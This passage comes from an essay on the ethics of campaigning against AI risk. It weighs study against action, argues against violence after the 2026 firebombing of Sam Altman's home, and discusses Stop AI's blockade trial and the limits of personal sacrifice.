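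Three years would be most of the time available to somebody who expects the transition in five. Whether even one year is worthwhile depends on how sure they are that their plan helps. Suppose a campaigner's work does ten units of good a year if she is right and ten units of harm if she is wrong, and a year of study would tell her which:

| How sure she is that her plan helps | Five years of action | One year of study, then four of action if the plan helps |
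|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 24 |
| 90% | 40 | 36 |

A person should study first if she is less than about 83% sure. That threshold is right only if study gives a very clear answer, which real study won't, so the true threshold is lower. Vinding himself accepts that people learn a lot by acting, and a few months of volunteering may teach someone more about a campaign than a year of reading.

One person who shared the organiser's fear of AI decided against supporting a pause after thinking about where the danger would come from. This person expected independent researchers with ordinary computers to discover much more powerful methods, and thought only AI built by the large companies could protect people from the result. If so, pausing the companies would make the transition more dangerous. Given the volunteer's beliefs, a year's delay becomes harmful if the danger grows by more than about 1.3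 percentage points during that year. This person's theory may well be wrong, but anyone who believes it has good reason not to campaign for a pause, even with a very high p(doom).

Another critic held off in 2024 because the most dangerous systems still seemed several years away. That was only a reason to wait, so anyone who decided on those grounds should have reconsidered by now.

### What do large stakes not permit?

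Used alone, the comparison would justify terrible acts. It counts a one-in-a-million chance of a year's delay as worth 6,300 years of life, far more than one victim could lose.

Someone tempted by this has usually made up the probability and ignored the chance of backfiring. Violence is an especially bad bet, since evidence from 1960s America suggests that it drives voters away. There is also a moral objection, whatever the odds. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, even if the operations would certainly succeed. People have rights that a favourable calculation can't remove, especially one based on guesses.

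Campaigners also depend on the restraint of companies and governments, which they want to give up an advantage because taking it would endanger everyone. The head of an AI company who believes that only he can be trusted with superintelligence could use the size of the stakes to justify deceiving regulators. Campaigners can't object to that if they think large stakes excuse their own side from ordinary rules.

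According to federal charges, a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early on April 10, 2026, then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI critics of inspiring political violence. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of such attacks.

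AI-risk groups condemned the attack at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it indefensible and rejected intimidation as well as violence. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that PauseAI and Stop AI, which uses more disruptive tactics, both said the suspect had never been a member. But he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026).

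According to the statement, without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. That is plausible, though a single case can't show whether the group restrained him at all. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* adds that such attacks are morally wrong, as well as contrary to the group's aims. The moral objection matters because a group that rejected violence only for tactical reasons would have to reconsider whenever violence seemed more likely to work.

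### May campaigners break the law peacefully?

Campaigners disagree much more about civil disobedience. On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down outside it. Police told them they could continue on the pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. A jury convicted one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, on four minor charges, including trespassing. The district attorney said the jury had rejected endangering the public "as a means to an end" (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026). The judge later dismissed one charge on free-speech grounds.

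Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) quotes another researcher, David Krueger, who urged direct but non-violent action and compared the companies' work to holding a gun to everyone's head. On this view, the protesters were resisting a danger that others had imposed on them. Dickens agrees that they were justified, but he doesn't donate to Stop AI because the evidence on whether disruption works is mixed.

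In an online discussion, an opponent of blockades worried that one person's mistake could be enough to start one. If 100 people independently consider blocking an office, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking that a harmful blockade would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is over 99%. The opponent thought people should therefore consult others first and take their objections seriously. Climate activists can rely on wide expert agreement that more carbon dioxide is harmful, but there is no such agreement about extinction from AI. Early protests may also determine how the public sees the whole movement.

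So far the blockade has attracted little support. Only one news outlet came to Stop AI's press conference before the trial. The court let Kaufmyn work off her fines with 128 hours of community service, the equivalent of volunteering four hours a month for 32 months. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026) reports that the group had already begun to shift its focus from company executives to legislators at City Hall. But Kaufmyn's sentence brought attention that a letter would not have. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported Krueger's suggestion that people might one day see Kaufmyn as the Rosa Parks of AI risk. Others are still protesting. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two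 hours in August 2026 before police removed them.

A peaceful sit-in doesn't violate anyone's rights in the way that an attack does, and protesters who accept arrest show some respect for the law, so the moral case against a sit-in is much weaker than the case against violence. Someone who thinks a sit-in is permissible still faces the harder question of whether it does more good than the same hours of lawful work, and nobody has good evidence that it does.

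### How much sacrifice can morality demand?

If volunteering four hours a month easily passes the volunteer's test, volunteering another four probably does too. A strict utilitarian would tell her to keep adding hours until one more would harm her as much as it helped everyone else. With billions of lives at stake, she could have to give up almost everything.

Even a person who gives her own interests much more weight than those of strangers may have to leave her career to campaign. Suppose she counts a year of her own life as heavily as 1,000 years of strangers' lives, and that leaving a career she loves would be as bad for her as losing ten good years. She would still have to leave if campaigning had more than a 1 in 630,000 chance of winning a year's delay.

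Most people don't think morality requires extreme sacrifice. They admire someone who dies to save two strangers, but they don't blame a person who refuses. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and stopped after 30 days, saying his body was starting to shut down. Dario Amodei never replied to him. Nobody had a duty to go on that hunger strike, and such a duty would be hard to defend even if the strike had been much more likely to succeed.

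Another way to limit the duty is to ask each person only for a fair share. If a British campaign needs 10,000 volunteers and has 120, each of the 120 would have to do the work of about 83 people. It seems unfair to demand this of them because others didn't volunteer. But a fair share still requires some work, and four hours a month is a modest amount for somebody who believes the danger is real and campaigning has some chance of reducing it.

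People who build dangerous AI have stronger obligations than people who merely fail to stop it. An engineer who thinks her company's next model has a 10% chance of killing everyone is helping to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it. She can't object that morality doesn't require heroic sacrifices, because she would only have to stop doing something. Elmore advises people who care about safety not to work for such companies at all. Safety researchers who take jobs there can answer that they are making the models less dangerous, but they need better evidence for that than a volunteer needs to justify a Saturday at a march.
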